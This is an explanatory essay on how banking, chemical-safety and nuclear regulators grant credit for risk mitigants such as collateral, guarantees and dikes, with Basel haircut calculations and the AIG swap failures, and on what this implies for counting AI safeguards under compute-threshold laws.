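# Regulatory credit for risk mitigants in banking, chemical safety and nuclear licensing, and what would carry over to AI safeguards

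## What does it mean for a regulator to give credit for a safeguard?

Regulatory credit is a reduction in a rule's requirements that a regulator grants a company for having a recognised protection in place. A bank that holds collateral behind a loan may keep less capital against that loan. A chemical company with a dike around a tank may assume a smaller pool of spilled liquid when it calculates how far a toxic cloud would drift. Banking supervisors, chemical-safety agencies and nuclear regulators have granted such credit for decades, and all of them have had to decide which protections count and how much of their claimed value to accept.

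A regulator gives credit for a safeguard when it requires less of a company that has the safeguard than of an otherwise identical company without it. Much safety law instead orders companies to protect people, and a company that installs a sprinkler to comply with such a law gets no reduction in its other requirements.

Regulators give credit for safeguards for two main reasons. A requirement that ignores protections is too strict for careful firms or too lenient for careless ones, and a firm that earns credit for a protection has more reason to install it. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) relied on both reasons when it let companies count their own written limits on how full a tank may get. Such limits had a reliable record, and the agency wanted to encourage more of them. The danger is that credit replaces part of a fixed requirement with a protection that may not work. If it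 fails, the company has neither the protection nor the part of the requirement it replaced.

### Hazard before protection, and the risk that remains

Seveso III, the EU's law on chemical accidents (Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council, 2012), distinguishes hazard from risk. It defines a hazard as "the intrinsic property of a dangerous substance or physical situation" that could do damage, and a risk as the likelihood of a specific effect within a given period or in given circumstances. A better wall around a tank of chlorine lowers the risk to the neighbours without changing the hazard.

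Each field has its own measure of the hazard before protection. For a bank it is the money lent, for a chemical site the tonnes stored, and for a reactor the inventory of radioactive material. For an AI model it is capability, meaning what the model could help someone do, or do by itself, without safeguards. The remaining risk is the risk left after protections are applied. The term here covers the size of the harm as well as its likelihood, which is broader than the directive's definition, because many protections reduce only the size, as a dike does when it contains a leak it could not prevent.

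An inspector can usually measure the hazard, or at least count something close to it. Assessing the remaining risk requires judging whether a protection will work when it is needed. A rule based on the hazard is therefore easy to check but doesn't reward good protection. A rule based on the remaining risk does reward it, but depends on someone's claim that the protection works.

The two are not always easy to distinguish. A company that replaces a large tank with a small one has reduced the hazard itself. If it instead keeps the large tank and tells its staff to fill it only halfway, it has also reduced the hazard, but only for as long as the staff obey.

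### A pawned watch

Suppose a town requires every moneylender to keep a strongbox with cash equal to 10% of its unsecured loans. A lender who lends a customer $1,000 without security must put $100 in the box. The customer then leaves a gold watch as security for the loan.

The watch is a *mitigant*, a banking term for anything that lowers the chance or the size of harm. The term is also useful for chemical plants, reactors and AI models. To receive any credit, a mitigant must first meet an *eligibility rule*. This town accepts only goods that the lender may lawfully sell if the customer does not pay. It refuses the customer's own IOU, which would lose its value just when the lender needed it. The next step is *verification*, in which a jeweller with no stake in the loan confirms that the watch is genuine, values it at $800 and checks it again every six months.

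The town deducts a fixed 25% from the gold's $800 value, because gold prices move and a lender who has to sell in a hurry gets a poor price. This deduction, called a *haircut*, leaves $600 of recognised value and $400 of uncovered loan, so the cash requirement drops from $100 to $40. The $60 reduction is the *credit*.

A watch worth $2,000 would reduce the requirement to zero, since its value after the haircut, $1,500, is more than the loan. The town prevents this with a *floor*, a minimum of $20 that must stay in the box for every loan, whatever the watch is worth. It also sorts lenders into *tiers*, classes that determine which duties apply. Anyone with more than $1 million out on loan must hire an outside auditor, and because the town counts only the money lent, holding watches as collateral doesn't move a lender out of that tier.

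The potential loss has always been $1,000. If the jeweller mistook a fake watch for a real one and the customer disappears, the lender loses $1,000 and has $40 in the box instead of $100.

### The three regimes

In banking, the harm to avoid is a bank failing because its borrowers stop paying, which can cause losses for depositors, other banks or taxpayers. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, a group of central banks and supervisors, writes international standards that national authorities turn into rules. A bank must fund part of its lending with capital, which is mostly shareholders' money and absorbs losses first. The amount of capital required depends on each loan's risk weight, a percentage that is higher for riskier borrowers. The credit-mitigation chapter of the Committee's *Standardised approach*, in the version due to take effect in November 2028, has rules similar to much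 of the watch example. A bank must have the legal right to seize or sell the collateral promptly if the borrower defaults. Securities issued by the borrower do not qualify. Under the simpler of the chapter's two methods for collateral, the bank must revalue it at least every six months, and the covered part of the loan generally keeps a risk weight of at least 20%.

Chemical-safety regulators try to prevent fires, explosions and toxic releases, and to limit the damage from those that happen. In the EU, the Seveso III Directive applies to sites that hold listed substances above set quantities, and national authorities supervise the companies that run them. The quantity held determines whether a site is in the lower or upper tier. The operator of an upper-tier site must write a safety report demonstrating that it has identified its major-accident hazards and taken the necessary measures against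 them. In the United States, the EPA enforces separate rules under *Title 40* of the Code of Federal Regulations, which require a company to calculate how far a release could travel and estimate how many people live within that distance.

Seveso III excludes radiation hazards, which nuclear regulators handle. In the United States, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses the companies that operate reactors and guards against releases of radioactive material that reach the public. Its central idea is defence in depth, the use of successive layers of protection so that no single failure leads to serious harm. *Historical Review and Observations of Defense-in-Depth* (Drouin, Wagner and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a ship, which is less likely to be left adrift if it has four reasonably reliable engines than if it has one, however much effort goes into perfecting that one. Engines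 of different types are better still. The review traces the idea in reactor safety back to 1957 and finds that the NRC's own documents have not defined it consistently since. This inconsistency matters for credit because a regulator who wants to trade one layer against another needs to know how many layers are enough.

### Four places where credit can act

A regulator can give credit for a safeguard by placing the company in a different tier or changing the size of a requirement within a tier. It can also let the safeguard count in a prescribed accident analysis, or relax the rules for particular equipment or operations because the safeguard is in place.

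Credit that moves a company into a lighter regulatory tier is usually worth the most, because it removes a whole set of duties. The American chemical rules sort processes into three programs, of which Program 1 is the lightest. The EPA's *How many worst-case release scenarios must be analyzed* explains that, to qualify for Program 1, a company must demonstrate that the worst-case release would affect no public receptor, meaning roughly any place off the site where members of the public may be. The company may count a dike in that calculation if the dike would survive the accident and still work. Together, these provisions imply that a good enough dike can help move a process into Program 1.

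Credit that reduces the size of a requirement can vary in amount. Better collateral lowers a bank's capital charge, but the bank keeps the same supervisor and reporting duties. If the collateral is overvalued, the bank holds less capital than it should, but the rest of its supervision still applies.

In an accident analysis, a company calculates the effects of an accident specified by the regulator, such as the loss of everything in the largest vessel. The regulator also specifies which protections the company may assume will work. The EPA's rules allow the worst-case scenario to include passive mitigation, which needs no human, mechanical or other energy input, but they allow active mitigation, such as a sprinkler, only in the milder "alternative" scenarios. Similarly, reactor designers must show that a safety system does its job even if one of its components fails. This kind of credit changes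 the calculated result rather than directly reducing a requirement, so its effect on the company depends on how the regulator uses that result.

The last kind of credit is the narrowest and leaves the licence and its main conditions unchanged. If a nuclear operator shows that the plant's other protections keep the added risk small, the regulator may let it keep a spare pump out of service longer during repairs, or hold a component of little safety importance to ordinary industrial standards.

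| Regime | Hazard before protection | Where credit acts |
|---|---|---|
| Banking (Basel) | Money lent | Size of the capital requirement |
| EU chemical sites (Seveso III) | Tonnes of listed substances | Very little: quantity sets the tier, and safeguards are duties |
| US chemical sites (EPA) | Quantity in the largest vessel or pipe | Accident analysis and, through it, sometimes the tier |
| US nuclear plants (NRC) | Radioactive inventory | Accident analysis; rules for equipment and operation |

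### Why the question arises for AI

An AI safeguard is a measure that limits harm from an AI model. Developers use several kinds, often together. Refusal training teaches the model itself to decline dangerous requests, such as for help making a pathogen. Filters are separate programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block those that look dangerous. Account checks identify customers, and a developer may reserve riskier functions for those it has vetted. In monitoring, staff or software look across many conversations for patterns that can't be seen in any single request. These measures generally leave the model's underlying capability in place, just as a dike around a chlorine tank leaves the chlorine in the tank. A model that refuses to describe a synthesis may well still be able to describe it.

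Several recent laws set a model's tier by its training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train it. Under *Article 51* of the EU's AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities". It is then classed as a model "with systemic risk", and its provider takes on extra duties. *California SB 53* (2025) sets the threshold for a "frontier model" ten times higher, at 10²⁶, and places the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. New York legislators later replaced a threshold based on dollar cost with California's definition, almost word for word, according to the law firm Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). The amended law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements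 for Frontier AI Developers* (2026).

A common rule of thumb shows what the number contains. Training takes roughly six operations for each parameter (an adjustable number inside the model) and each token (a word or piece of a word in the training text). A model with 100 billion parameters, trained on 20 trillion tokens, needs about

6 × 10¹¹ × (2 × 10¹³) = 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations,

which puts it just over the European line. The formula has no term for how often the model refuses, or for whether a filter stands in front of it. If anything, safeguards push the number up. California's count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a developer who trains a model further to make it refuse dangerous requests adds a little to its total.

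There are still good reasons to choose such a measure. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) point out that compute combines a model's size and the amount of its training data in a single figure that developers can estimate fairly easily. Developers also plan their computing in advance, so they can know before training starts whether they will cross the threshold. California's legislators had similar concerns. They told the state's Department of Technology to consider, in its annual review of the definitions, whether a developer can tell early on that the law will apply, how simple that is to determine, and whether outsiders can verify it. A safeguard would do badly on all three criteria. Nobody can test a filter before it exists, and an outsider can test it only with the developer's cooperation or by attacking it.

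Compute is a weaker measure because it is only an indication of how capable a model is likely to be, whereas tonnes of chlorine are the hazard itself, or very nearly. The Commission itself calls compute an "imperfect proxy". Its guidelines give the example of a model trained only to play chess, with ten times the compute that normally marks a general-purpose model. The model still falls outside that category because it can do so little else.

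Two developers who use the same compute can therefore have the same duties even if one has spent heavily on safeguards and the other has not. The laws treat safeguards mainly as duties. In California, a large developer must publish how it applies mitigations and how it uses third parties to assess their effectiveness. In the EU, a provider may use Article 52 to contest its model's classification, but the Commission's guidelines exclude safeguards as a ground.

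Federal rules in the United States are still unwritten. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes three proposals before Congress in early December 2026. All three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to oversee evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. The MONITOR Act would require approval before any release, and the SAFE AI Act would place government evaluators inside the companies to test models before deployment. Under any of these proposals, evaluators would have to decide whether to test the bare model or the model with its filters and account checks switched on. The EPA faced much the same choice when it let companies count the dike, but not the sprinkler, in the worst case.

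## How do the Basel rules decide which collateral and guarantees count, and for how much?

Banking supervisors have gone further than chemical or nuclear regulators in specifying how to calculate regulatory credit. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision sets out the calculation in CRE22, the credit-mitigation chapter of its *Standardised approach*. The chapter covers collateral, guarantees and credit derivatives (contracts that pay a bank when a borrower defaults). It applies to ordinary lending by banks that use the Committee's standard risk weights instead of estimating their own.

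A bank's risk-weighted assets are the sum of its loans, each multiplied by the borrower's risk weight. The bank must hold capital worth at least 8% of that sum. A loan of 100 to a company with a 100% risk weight therefore requires 8 of capital. If the company's risk weight were 20%, the same loan would count as 20 and require 1.6. National supervisors add buffers on top of the 8%.

A mitigant can lower this requirement by letting the bank either apply the borrower's weight to a smaller amount or use a lower weight for the part of the loan that the mitigant covers.

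### The general conditions

A bank gets no credit for a mitigant until it meets some general conditions. The contract must bind all the parties, and the bank must be able to enforce it in every relevant jurisdiction. The bank must do enough legal review to have a "well-founded legal basis" for concluding that it meets these requirements, and must keep checking that the conclusion still holds. A London bank that lends to a Brazilian company against bonds in a Luxembourg account would probably need to check the law in all three places.

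The bank must also meet the Committee's disclosure standard. Otherwise, it must hold as much capital as it would without the protection.

The Basel rules forbid banks from counting the same protection twice. Suppose a bond has a high rating, and so a low risk weight, only because an insurer guarantees it. A bank that owns the bond may use the low weight, but it can't also claim credit for the guarantee.

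The borrower's credit quality must not have a "material positive correlation" with the mitigant. This condition addresses wrong-way risk, the risk that protection loses value when it is needed. The ban on the borrower's own securities follows from this condition, which also covers less direct links. For example, an airline might pledge shares in a company that leases aircraft to it, and a slump in air travel would hurt both. The chapter sets no threshold for "material" and no test for correlation, so the bank makes the first judgement and its supervisor can only challenge it. This is the vaguest of the conditions, and the collapse of protection from the insurer AIG in 2008 suggests that it may also be the most important.

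Some conditions apply to the bank itself, which needs clear procedures for selling collateral quickly and enough staff and systems to demand more collateral when prices fall. The Committee measures whether the staff and systems are sufficient by how promptly and accurately the bank makes and answers such demands. If another firm holds the collateral, the bank must take reasonable steps to ensure that the firm keeps it separate from the firm's own assets. The Committee also acknowledges that mitigants bring new risks, such as legal disputes or a market with no buyers. A supervisor who thinks a bank controls these risks badly may require the bank to hold extra capital.

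Under the Basel rules, a loan with a mitigant never needs more capital than an identical loan without one. If a loan has both collateral and a guarantee, the bank must divide it into a portion covered by each and calculate the capital for the two separately. A guarantee that backs up collateral on the same portion therefore does not reduce the capital requirement any further, even though it makes the loan safer. Nuclear regulators, by contrast, require this kind of layered protection, which they call defence in depth.

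### The list of eligible collateral

The Committee's closed list of financial collateral contains cash on deposit with the lending bank, gold, shares in a main stock index, and investment funds that publish a daily price and hold only assets from the list. It also contains bonds rated at least BB– for governments, or at least BBB–, the lowest "investment grade" rating, for companies and banks. An unrated bond issued by a bank can qualify if it meets further tests. For example, it must be listed on an exchange, and the lender must have no information suggesting that it deserves a rating below BBB–.

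Some countries, including the United States, do not allow regulators to rely on credit ratings. Supervisors there may instead accept bonds from "investment grade" companies, meaning companies with adequate capacity to pay their debts in good times and bad. The supervisor must also be confident that the bank could sell the bonds.

The Committee doesn't accept resecuritisations as collateral, whatever their rating. A securitisation is a bond backed by a pool of loans, and a resecuritisation is backed by a pool of such bonds. Many resecuritisations had top ratings before the 2008 crisis and then lost most of their value.

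The list also leaves out most of what an ordinary company owns. Factories, inventory and unpaid invoices earn no credit under CRE22, and another chapter covers mortgages. Banks that had permission to use their own borrower ratings worked from a longer list, set out in the version of the Basel Committee's *IRB approach* effective from December 2019. It accepted invoices and property but gave them little credit, because such assets are hard to value and slow to sell. To treat a loan of 100 as fully secured, a bank needed 125 of invoices or 140 of property. Even then, it had to assume that it would lose 35% of the secured part if the borrower defaulted, compared with 45% for an ordinary unsecured loan.

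### The simple approach and its floor

A bank chooses between two methods for collateral and must use the same one for all its ordinary lending. Under one, the simple approach, the covered part of the loan takes the collateral's risk weight instead of the borrower's. The collateral must stay pledged for at least the life of the loan.

Suppose a bank lends 100 to a company with a 100% risk weight and holds 80 of AA-rated corporate bonds as collateral. Bonds of that quality have a 20% risk weight, so the risk-weighted amount is 80 × 20% + 20 × 100% = 36, and the capital requirement is 8% of that, or 2.88.

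Because of the 20% floor, better or additional collateral soon stops reducing the capital requirement. Even if the borrower pledged bonds worth 500, the loan would still count as 20 and need 1.6 of capital. The floor substitutes for adjustments that the simple approach leaves out. A bank using this approach applies no haircut for falling prices, and the Committee cites the floor as its reason for requiring no special treatment when the collateral is in another currency.

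A few very safe arrangements are exempt from the floor. The weight can drop to zero if the collateral is cash on deposit in the same currency as the loan, or government bonds that themselves have a zero weight, provided the bank first deducts 20% from the bonds' market value. Some short-term lending against government securities gets a weight of 10%, or zero if the other party is, for instance, a central bank or another bank.

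### The comprehensive approach

The comprehensive approach keeps the borrower's risk weight and shrinks the loan. The bank calculates

E* = max(0, E × (1 + He) − C × (1 − Hc − Hfx)).

E is the current value of what the bank has lent, and C is the current value of the collateral. Hc is the haircut on the collateral, and Hfx is a further haircut that applies only if the loan and the collateral are in different currencies. The haircut He is zero for a cash loan, but applies when the bank has lent securities, because their price may rise before the borrower returns them. E* is the exposure that remains after credit for the collateral.

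The Committee fixes the haircuts. For bonds they depend on the rating, the time left until the bond matures and the kind of issuer.

| Rating and remaining life of the bond | Government bonds | Corporate and bank bonds |
|---|---|---|
| AAA to AA–, up to 1 year | 0.5% | 1% |
| AAA to AA–, over 3 and up to 5 years | 2% | 4% |
| AAA to AA–, over 10 years | 4% | 12% |
| A+ to BBB–, over 3 and up to 5 years | 3% | 6% |
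| A+ to BBB–, over 10 years | 6% | 20% |
| BB+ to BB–, any length | 15% | Not eligible |

Cash in the same currency as the exposure has no haircut. Gold and shares in a main index have a 20% haircut, and other listed shares, which only the comprehensive approach accepts, have a 30% haircut. If the collateral and the exposure are in different currencies, a further 8% haircut applies.

These figures assume that the bank values the collateral every day and would need ten business days to close out the deal after a default. The price can move against the bank during this time, called the holding period. The Committee sets a minimum holding period for each kind of transaction: five business days for repos (short loans of cash against securities), ten for derivatives and lending to investors who trade on credit, and 20 for ordinary secured loans. Contracts for repos and derivatives let the bank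 demand more collateral whenever prices fall, but ordinary loan contracts generally do not.

To adjust a haircut for a different holding period or less frequent valuation, the bank uses

H = H10 × √((NR + TM − 1) / 10),

where H10 is the figure in the table, TM is the minimum holding period and NR is the number of business days between valuations. The sum under the root is roughly the longest time for which the price can drift unobserved. If a bank values the collateral every five days, its last valuation may already be four days old when the borrower defaults, and the sale then takes another TM days. The square root comes from a standard assumption about prices. If each day's movement is independent of the last, the typical size of the total movement grows with the square root of the number of days. In a crisis prices often fall for days on end, and the formula then understates the loss.

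### A worked example

Under the comprehensive approach, the same loan of 100 in cash with the same 80 of AA-rated corporate bonds works out as follows. The bonds have four years left, the pledge lasts as long as the loan, and the bank revalues the bonds daily. The haircut in the table is 4%. Because this is an ordinary secured loan, the holding period is 20 days:

H = 4% × √((1 + 20 − 1) / 10) = 4% × √2 = 5.66%

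E* = 100 − 80 × (1 − 0.0566) = 24.5

Capital = 24.5 × 100% × 8% = 1.96

The bonds cut the capital requirement from 8 to 1.96. If they were in a different currency from the loan, the 8% currency haircut would also apply, scaled up in the same way to 11.31%. The exposure would then be 100 − 80 × (1 − 0.0566 − 0.1131) = 33.6, and the capital requirement would be 2.69.

Changing one assumption at a time shows what matters most.

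| Collateral for a loan of 100 | Total haircut | Remaining exposure | Capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 100 | 8.00 |
| 80 of AA bonds, valued daily | 5.66% | 24.5 | 1.96 |
| The same, valued every six months | 15.2% | 32.1 | 2.57 |
| The same, valued daily, in another currency | 17.0% | 33.6 | 2.69 |
| 80 of BBB bonds, valued daily | 8.5% | 26.8 | 2.14 |
| 80 of BB+ bonds, valued daily | Not eligible | 100 | 8.00 |

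A bank that revalues its collateral twice a year instead of daily needs about 30% more capital for this loan. Here the Committee lets the bank decide whether the capital saved by daily valuation is worth the extra work.

The last two rows show a weakness in the rules. The capital requirement barely changes when the bonds are downgraded from AA to BBB, but a further downgrade from BBB– to BB+ nearly quadruples it, even though the bonds may be worth only a little less than the day before. Downgrades tend to cluster in recessions, so many banks could lose this credit at about the same time, when capital is hardest to raise.

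The comprehensive approach also has no 20% floor, so collateral of 106 in these AA bonds would reduce the exposure, and the capital requirement for the loan, to zero. A separate Basel rule, the leverage ratio, provides some protection against overconfidence. It requires capital of at least 3% of a bank's total exposure, and neither collateral nor guarantees reduce how much an ordinary loan adds to that total. If the leverage ratio already required the bank to hold more capital than the risk-based rules did, the zero requirement on this loan would be of little use to it.

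### How a poor record cuts credit

Some deals need a longer holding period. Banks group their trades with each counterparty into netting sets, in which gains and losses legally offset each other. If a netting set has more than 5,000 trades at any point in a quarter, the minimum period in the next quarter is 20 business days, because a set that large takes longer to unwind. The minimum is also 20 business days if any trade in the set involves collateral that would be hard to sell. A bank must judge this for stressed markets, so an asset that normally sells easily may still count as illiquid.

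A third adjustment depends on the bank's record of disputes over margin calls, which are demands for more collateral after prices have moved. These disputes usually arise because the two firms value the trades differently. If a netting set has had more than two long disputes over the previous two quarters, the bank must double the minimum holding period for the next two quarters. A dispute is long if it outlasts the bank's own estimate of how long it would take to close out the trades after a default.

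Suppose a bank has lent an investor 100 in cash against 100 of the same AA bonds, with daily margin calls. The ten-day haircut of 4% leaves an exposure of 4. After a third long dispute, the holding period becomes 20 days and the haircut rises to 5.66%, which raises the exposure by 41%, to 5.66. Nobody has to find the bank at fault or decide how serious the disputes were. The bank returns to the normal haircut after two quarters if the disputes have stopped.

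The trigger works because collateral that a bank has to dispute for weeks takes longer to turn into cash, and the holding period measures that time. But the rule depends on banks to count their own disputes honestly, and a bank with a high estimate of its close-out time has fewer to count.

### Guarantees and credit derivatives

A guarantee is a promise rather than an asset, so the Committee restricts how the provider can get out of it. The bank's claim on the provider must be direct, and the contract must name the loans it covers so that the extent of the cover is indisputable. The guarantee must be irrevocable unless the bank stops paying for it. The provider may not shorten the cover or raise its price as the borrower's condition worsens, since it could then make the cover unaffordable just before a default. The guarantee must also be unconditional, with no clause outside the bank's direct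 control that would excuse the provider from paying on time.

When the borrower fails to pay, the bank must be able to claim payment from the guarantor without first suing the borrower. A credit derivative contract must state who decides whether a default has happened, and the protection seller may not decide alone. The industry leaves this decision to a panel called the Determinations Committee. The Basel Committee accepts this because the buyer can ask the panel for a ruling and the panel is independent of the seller.

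Governments, banks and other regulated financial firms can provide protection, and so can other companies of sufficient credit quality. All of them need a lower risk weight than the borrower. Where regulators don't use ratings, the rule for these other companies repeats the requirement that a guarantor's creditworthiness must not rise and fall with that of the loans it guarantees. The Committee gives no credit for contracts that cover a basket of loans but end after paying out on only one default.

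If a guarantee qualifies, the bank replaces the borrower's risk weight with the guarantor's on the covered part. Suppose another bank, with a 30% risk weight, guarantees 80 of the loan of 100. The risk-weighted amount is then 80 × 30% + 20 × 100% = 44, and the capital requirement is 3.52.

Substitution is strict in one respect. The lender loses money on the covered part only if the borrower and the guarantor both fail. If their chances of failing in a given year were 2% and 1%, and the two events were independent, the chance of both would be 0.02%. Substitution still treats the covered part as a loan to the guarantor, with its 1% risk. The 2019 version of the Committee's rules for banks with their own ratings was less strict, as it included an optional "double default" formula for some protection from regulated or well-rated financial firms. The objection to such a formula is that borrowers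 and guarantors often fail in the same recession.

In another respect substitution is generous, because a guarantee in the same currency and of the same length as the loan has no haircut, so all 80 counts. The adjustment depends entirely on the guarantor's risk weight, and if the guarantor is weaker than its rating suggests, nothing else in the calculation corrects for that.

The Committee does reduce credit for gaps in what a contract covers. A credit derivative should pay out if the borrower misses a payment, goes bankrupt or restructures the debt, meaning that lenders agree to forgive or postpone part of it. If the contract leaves out restructuring, as some do, the bank may recognise at most 60% of the protection or of the loan, whichever is smaller. In the example, a derivative of 80 would count as 48, and the capital would rise from 3.52 to 5.31. The cut does not apply to a company's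 debt if every lender would have to agree to a restructuring and the country has a well-established bankruptcy code, because a forced restructuring is then unlikely. The chapter does not explain how the 60% was derived; it is a round number for a known gap that is hard to measure.

A provider may also agree to pay only for losses above a threshold. The part below the threshold gets a risk weight of 1,250%, so the bank must hold capital equal to that full amount (1,250% × 8% = 100%).

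### Protection that ends too soon

Protection that expires before the loan leaves the bank exposed for the rest of the term. Under the simple approach, such collateral earns nothing. For guarantees, credit derivatives and the comprehensive approach, the bank scales the credit down:

Pa = P × (t − 0.25) / (T − 0.25)

P is the amount of protection after any haircuts. T is the remaining life of the loan in years, capped at five, and t is the remaining life of the protection, capped at T. The protection must have had an original term of at least a year, and it gets no credit once it has less than three months left.

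A guarantee of 80 with three years to run, on a loan with five, counts as 80 × 2.75 / 4.75 = 46.3. It counts as 37.3 a year later and 21.8 a year after that. The credit reaches zero when three months remain, so the bank's requirement rises gradually rather than all at once on the day the guarantee ends. Because the formula caps both maturities at five years, five years of protection on a 20-year loan counts in full, and the bank loses credit only when the protection has less than five years left.

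Banks must measure the lives of both the loan and the protection conservatively. The loan's life is the longest time the borrower could take to repay, including any grace period. If the seller has the right to end the protection early, the protection's life runs only to the first date the seller could do so.

### The American proposals of March 2026

The United States has not yet settled its version of the Basel standards. In March 2026 the Federal Reserve and two other federal banking agencies proposed new capital rules and withdrew the set they had proposed in 2023. One proposal applies to the largest banks and another to most of the rest. According to a Federal Reserve (2026) fact sheet, the largest banks would calculate one set of risk-based capital ratios. They now calculate two, and the lower one binds.

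The law firm Debevoise's *Federal Banking Agencies’ Basel III Endgame Mulligan* (2026) describes the proposed changes for mitigants, most of which would make regulatory credit easier to get. The current American version of the simple approach requires a collateral agreement that lasts for the life of the loan, and collateral in the loan's own currency. The agencies would replace the first requirement with a test of whether the bank can close out the deal promptly. They would also accept collateral in other currencies, with a haircut that starts at 8% and grows if the bank revalues the collateral less often.

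The agencies would also revise the haircuts, with finer categories for corporate bonds and higher haircuts for shares. Banks would get more recognition for offsetting and diversified positions. The agencies have dropped the 2023 proposal's minimum haircuts for repos and similar deals, and its rule that some companies' bonds could count as collateral only if the issuer had publicly traded securities. Stricter changes are rarer, but the proposal for smaller banks would end credit for derivatives that pay out on only one default in a basket.

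The most notable addition is a new kind of mitigant, the prepaid arrangement. In a credit-linked note, for example, an investor pays the bank cash at the start, and the bank later returns it minus any losses on the loans covered. Such deals did not always qualify before, because the cash did not always meet the definition of financial collateral. According to *US Banking Regulators Propose Reforms to Capital Requirements* (2026), by the law firm Mayer Brown, a bank could claim credit up to the full amount of the protection, for any type of exposure. Of the changes, this one perhaps has the best justification on safety grounds, because the bank already has the money and doesn't depend on the investor being able to pay when a borrower defaults.

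The Federal Reserve's board approved the proposals by six votes to one, National Mortgage News reported in *Basel, G-SIB proposals lower bank capital across the board*. The dissenter, Michael Barr, called the reductions in capital "unnecessary and unwise". His published objection concerned the overall amount of capital, not the treatment of collateral or guarantees.

The proposals were not yet final in the first week of December 2026, so the final text may differ. Michelle Bowman, the Federal Reserve's vice chair for supervision, told Congress on 1 December that she expected a final vote by the end of the year (Schroeder, *Bowman*, Reuters, 2026). *The Fed Votes Thursday on Bank Capital*, an investor newsletter article (Gayed, 2026), cites an official notice that schedules the vote for 10 December.

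### Fixed haircuts or the bank's own models

The American agencies would also end the largest banks' use of their own models to set capital for credit risk. The Committee's Basel II rules of 2004 let approved banks estimate their own haircuts, but its 2017 revision already removed that option from the standardised approach. With a supervisor's approval, a bank may still model its exposure on derivatives and repos, including the effect of collateral. For trading losses, the American agencies would make a standard method the default. A bank could use its own models instead only with approval and only for trading desks where they prove robust, according to Simpson Thacher's *Basel III Endgame Evolution* (2026).

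The argument for models is that they can be more accurate. The fixed table gives the same 4% haircut to every AA-rated corporate bond with between three and five years left, whether it is widely traded or changes hands twice a month. A bank with good price records can estimate the haircut more accurately, and if its capital depends on the estimate, it has a reason to keep good records. Fixed haircuts also invite legal gaming, because a borrower will tend to pledge the riskiest of the bonds with the same haircut, and the bank gets the same credit for it.

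One argument against letting banks use their own models is that they benefit from low estimates. If the bank in the worked example could replace the 4% haircut with its own estimate of 2%, its capital for the loan would fall from 1.96 to 1.78. On $10 billion of similar loans, that is about $18 million less capital, and a supervisor would have to examine the bank's data and methods to find out whether the lower figure was right. Models also tend to rely on recent prices, so a long calm period makes lower haircuts look justified shortly before higher ones are needed. Letting banks estimate how much a protection is worth can also let them largely decide which protections count. Under the 2019 rules, the Basel Committee put "no limits to the range of eligible guarantors" for banks that used their own ratings and also estimated their own losses, though each guarantee still had to meet minimum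 requirements.

The American agencies propose a middle course for corporate loans. A bank could use its own rating system to decide which companies are investment grade and so qualify for a 65% risk weight, but the weight itself would be fixed. According to Debevoise, the bank would also have to use those ratings in its material business or risk decisions and have the system independently validated at least once a year. The first requirement is clever because a bank that inflated its borrowers' ratings to hold less capital would also be misinforming its own lending decisions.

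The fixed table looks like the better default for protections that many firms hold and that trade at public prices. It is crude, but an outsider can check the result with simple arithmetic, and banks can't negotiate smaller haircuts. Its main danger is that if the Committee sets a haircut too low, every bank that holds that kind of collateral will have too little capital at once, and they may all have to sell it together.

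## Why did credit protection from AIG and the monoline insurers fail when it was needed?

Replacing a borrower's risk weight with a guarantor's makes sense only if the guarantor can still pay when borrowers default. Before 2008, banks bought protection from the insurer AIG and from specialist bond insurers called monolines, most of which had top credit ratings. These firms promised to cover far more mortgage losses than they could afford, and they ran short of money in the same slump that caused the losses.

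### Wrong-way risk

The Basel Committee's *Counterparty credit risk* (2026), guidelines for banks, distinguishes two forms of wrong-way risk. General wrong-way risk arises when a bank's counterparties, the firms on the other side of its contracts, become more likely to default as markets worsen. Specific wrong-way risk arises when, because of the nature of its transactions with the bank, a counterparty tends to owe the bank more as it weakens.

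In the earlier example, the borrower has a 2% chance of failing in a given year and the guarantor has a 1% chance. If their failures were independent, the chance that both fail would be 0.02%. But if both fail only in slumps, the protection has general wrong-way risk. For example, if slumps happen one year in ten, the borrower could have a 20% chance of failing in a slump and the guarantor a 10% chance. Averaged over all years, their chances would still be 2% and 1%, but the chance that both fail would be 10% × 20% × 10% = 0.2%, ten times as high as if their failures were independent.

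If the guarantor is instead a subsidiary that gets all its income from the borrower, it fails whenever the borrower does, so the guarantee is worthless. This is called specific wrong-way risk.

A supervisor can often find specific wrong-way risk by asking who owns or depends on whom. General wrong-way risk is harder to find. In the example, an analyst who studied the two firms separately would get 2% and 1% whether or not their failures were linked.

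### The swaps that banks bought for capital relief

AIG sold its protection through a subsidiary, AIG Financial Products, as credit default swaps, a type of credit derivative for which the buyer pays a regular fee. At the end of 2007, the subsidiary had sold $379 billion of these swaps, mainly to European banks, on pools of ordinary company loans and home mortgages. A separate group of swaps, totalling about $149 billion, included the ones on mortgage-backed securities that later ruined AIG.

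The US Congressional Oversight Panel's *The AIG Rescue, Its Impact on Markets, and the Government's Exit Strategy* (2010) explains how the European swaps reduced the capital that banks had to hold. Under Basel I, the Committee's 1988 rules, a bank with $1 billion of company loans needed $80 million of capital. The bank could divide the pool so that a junior layer absorbed the first $80 million of losses, and buy AIG's protection on the other $920 million. AIG sold the protection through Banque AIG, a regulated French bank, and Basel I gave claims on banks a 20% risk weight, so the capital required for the $920 million fell from $73.6 million to $14.7 million.

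AIG took on little risk in return. According to *Regulatory Capital Transactions* (Habayeb 2008), a confidential AIG memorandum, losses on the company loans would have to exceed 24.7% of the pool, on average, before AIG paid anything. The historical loss rate was 0.01%. Basel I still required as much capital for this remote layer of risk as for the layer that would lose money first.

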